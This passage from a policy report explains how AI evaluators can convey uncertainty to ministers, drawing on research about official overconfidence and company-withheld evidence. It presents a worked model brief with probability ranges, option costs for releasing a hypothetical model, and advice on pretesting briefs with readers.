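In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who were given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. This contradicts the common objection that precise figures make officials overconfident. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse.

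That overconfidence can be severe. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training that showed officials data on this pattern substantially reduced their overconfidence. In an AI briefing, it seems sensible to give a minister the evaluator's estimate before asking for an opinion.

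### Why experts withhold uncertainty

Officials cannot account for uncertainty that experts do not disclose. Fischhoff describes four reasons experts withhold it and suggests what decision-makers can do about each. The AI examples in the table were added for this report.

| Why the expert holds back | What the decision-maker can do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A number seems too precise, or the doubt seems too obvious to mention | Explain how the decision depends on it | "I will order a second test if the chance is above 2%" |
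| The audience might not understand | Insist on hearing it, and have the message tested | Ask for the miss rate as well as the word "passed" |
| Critics might punish honesty | Protect experts whose stated doubts were reasonable | Don't blame an evaluator because a 5% risk happened |
| The expert doesn't know how to express it | Ask for a standard format | Request a best estimate and a range every time |

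The first row requires a conversation with decision-makers before anyone writes the brief. Fischhoff breaks a decision into goals, options and beliefs about how likely each option is to achieve each goal. He recommends letting decision-makers describe the decision in their own words first, and only then raising issues they have missed. An evaluator who skips this may write a page about the chance that a model can design a toxin when the minister is deciding whether to fund a testing laboratory.

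Protecting experts is probably the hardest of the four, since a minister under attack has a strong incentive to blame the adviser. One surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster, so it helps to keep a record of forecasts that lets people check whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

An Institute of Medicine committee recommends putting numbers beside verbal probabilities when briefing decision-makers, since even the EPA's senior science advisers interpreted the words very differently. It also wants the agency to explain which uncertainties it can reduce soon. An AI developer could run more evaluations within weeks, but nobody can quickly find out how capable models will be in 2030. Some specialists object that this distinction makes an analysis too complicated, so a brief should use it only when policymakers could delay the decision.

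The committee describes a study in which seven former senior EPA officials used seven tables and charts to decide on a hypothetical air pollution rule. They found the tables easy to interpret. They also valued a chart that listed the sources of uncertainty and how much each one mattered, partly because it prepared them to defend their choice. They found a familiar bell-shaped curve easy to read, but almost all said it inclined them towards the middle option. The study is too small to establish which format is best, and the committee found no definitive research to support uniform rules.

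### Evidence the reader cannot inspect

A minister often has to rely on evidence that a company keeps secret. Cotra argued in September 2026 that outside evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify.

She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods, which are legally and socially difficult to share in private. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. And other people could judge the quality of an evaluator's work, which would make it harder for companies to hire lenient evaluators unnoticed. The third benefit is the most useful to a minister, who will rarely read the evidence but can ask an independent scientist to read it.

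Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because companies have trade secrets and evaluators have limited time. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explained its methods but left out the prompts and code. Readers can at least see what is missing, though Cotra was involved in that work and so isn't a neutral judge of how open it was.

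A brief should likewise say what the company withheld, whether the writer has seen it, who could veto, edit or delay publication, and whether anyone used that power. Anthropic did not use it on METR's October review.

A favourable review that the company could have vetoed is as informative as one it couldn't, if there was only one review and the company would have published a favourable one anyway. But if the company can commission several reviews and publish only the best, readers can't know how many unfavourable ones it blocked. Reviewers may also soften their criticism to get a report approved. The writer should therefore ask how many reviews the company commissioned, and treat silence about an expected review as a warning sign.

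### A model brief

The brief below concerns an invented evaluation. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence", so the brief describes the evidence as "weak" instead.

> **Decision.** You will decide on 30 June whether to let Model X go on general release without extra safeguards.
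>
> **Finding.** Model X did not show that it could carry out the dangerous task in two weeks of testing. It probably cannot, but our best estimate is that 5 in 100 models with this result could.
>
> **How we got this figure.** We assume that 20 of every 100 similar models can do the task. Our test would catch 16 of them and miss 4. It would also clear 72 of the 80 models that cannot do the task. About 4 of the 76 cleared models could therefore do it.
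>
> **Range.** The figure could be anywhere from 1 to 45 in 100. It is 1 if our test catches 95% of capable models. It is 45 if the test catches only half of them and 60 of every 100 similar models can do the task.
>
> **Evidence quality.** The evidence is weak. Nobody has measured how many models can do the task or how many our test misses, so both figures are our judgement.
>
> **Withheld evidence.** We have seen all the results. The developer removed the test questions from the public report but could not block publication.
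>
> **Options.** The table shows the average cost of each option in millions of dollars, using your department's estimates of the damage.
>
> | Option | If the chance is 1 in 100 | If it is 5 in 100 | If it is 45 in 100 |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Release now | 10 | 50 | 450 |
> | Run a second test, then release if the model passes | 8 | 16 | 95 |
> | Require safeguards now | 20 | 19 | 11 |
>
> **Advice.** We recommend requiring safeguards now. On average, they cost $3 million more than a second test if the chance is 5 in 100, but $84 million less if it is 45 in 100.
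>
> **What would change this advice.** We would prefer the second test if new evidence put the chance clearly below 6 in 100. For example, our test might catch nearly all of the models that colleagues had secretly trained to do the task.

A technical appendix would give the assumptions behind the costs. Here, releasing a dangerous model costs $1,000 million and unnecessary safeguards cost $20 million. The second test costs $4 million, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. At 5 in 100, its average cost is:

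```
4 + (0.05 × 0.20 × 1,000) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 20) = 15.9
```

The range changes the advice. Someone who saw only "5 in 100" would choose the second test, because it would cost $16 million rather than $19 million. The range shows that the second test would save $3 million if the best estimate is right but cost $84 million more at the top of the range. A minister who was confident that few models have the capability could still reasonably choose the second test.

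### Testing the brief on a few readers

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare number formats for AI risk among officials or the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines which harms to emphasise to mobilise people, but a message can persuade people who have misunderstood the number. A writer who wants to know whether a particular brief works therefore has to test it.

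Five or six readers are enough for a first test of the message, preferably advisers or civil servants who had no part in the evaluation. Fischhoff recommends asking readers to paraphrase the message, which reveals misunderstandings that asking "Is that clear?" would miss. They can then answer three questions about the model brief in their own words.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer to expect | Revision |
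|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 models that pass this test, how many could still do the task? | About 5, but possibly 1 to 45 | "None" | Put the 5 before the test result |
| | | "20", which is the base rate | Move the counts to an appendix and keep the conclusion |
| Why is the range so wide? | Nobody knows how many models can do the task or how many the test misses | "They got different results each time" | Name both unknowns before giving the range |
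| Why do the writers recommend safeguards? | They cost little more if the risk is low and much less if it is high | "The model is probably dangerous" | Repeat the 5 in 100 in the advice |

The last wrong answer is the mistake the technology experts probably made about bird flu. It is easy to overlook because a reader who gives it may still choose the recommended option, and the misunderstanding shows only later, when nothing bad happens and the advice looks alarmist.

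A small pretest is good at finding common mistakes. If a quarter of all readers would misread a sentence, there is an 82% chance that at least one of six test readers will do so. But even if all six understand it, up to 39% of readers could still be getting it wrong, by the same calculation as for a clean run of safety tests. The writer should test each revision on new people, since the first group has already had practice.

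Comparing two versions of a brief takes many more readers. To reliably detect an improvement from 40% to 60% correct answers, a researcher would need about 100 people for each version. Few offices could recruit that many for a single brief, but a safety institute that publishes regularly could send two versions of each brief to different officials and combine the results across briefs.
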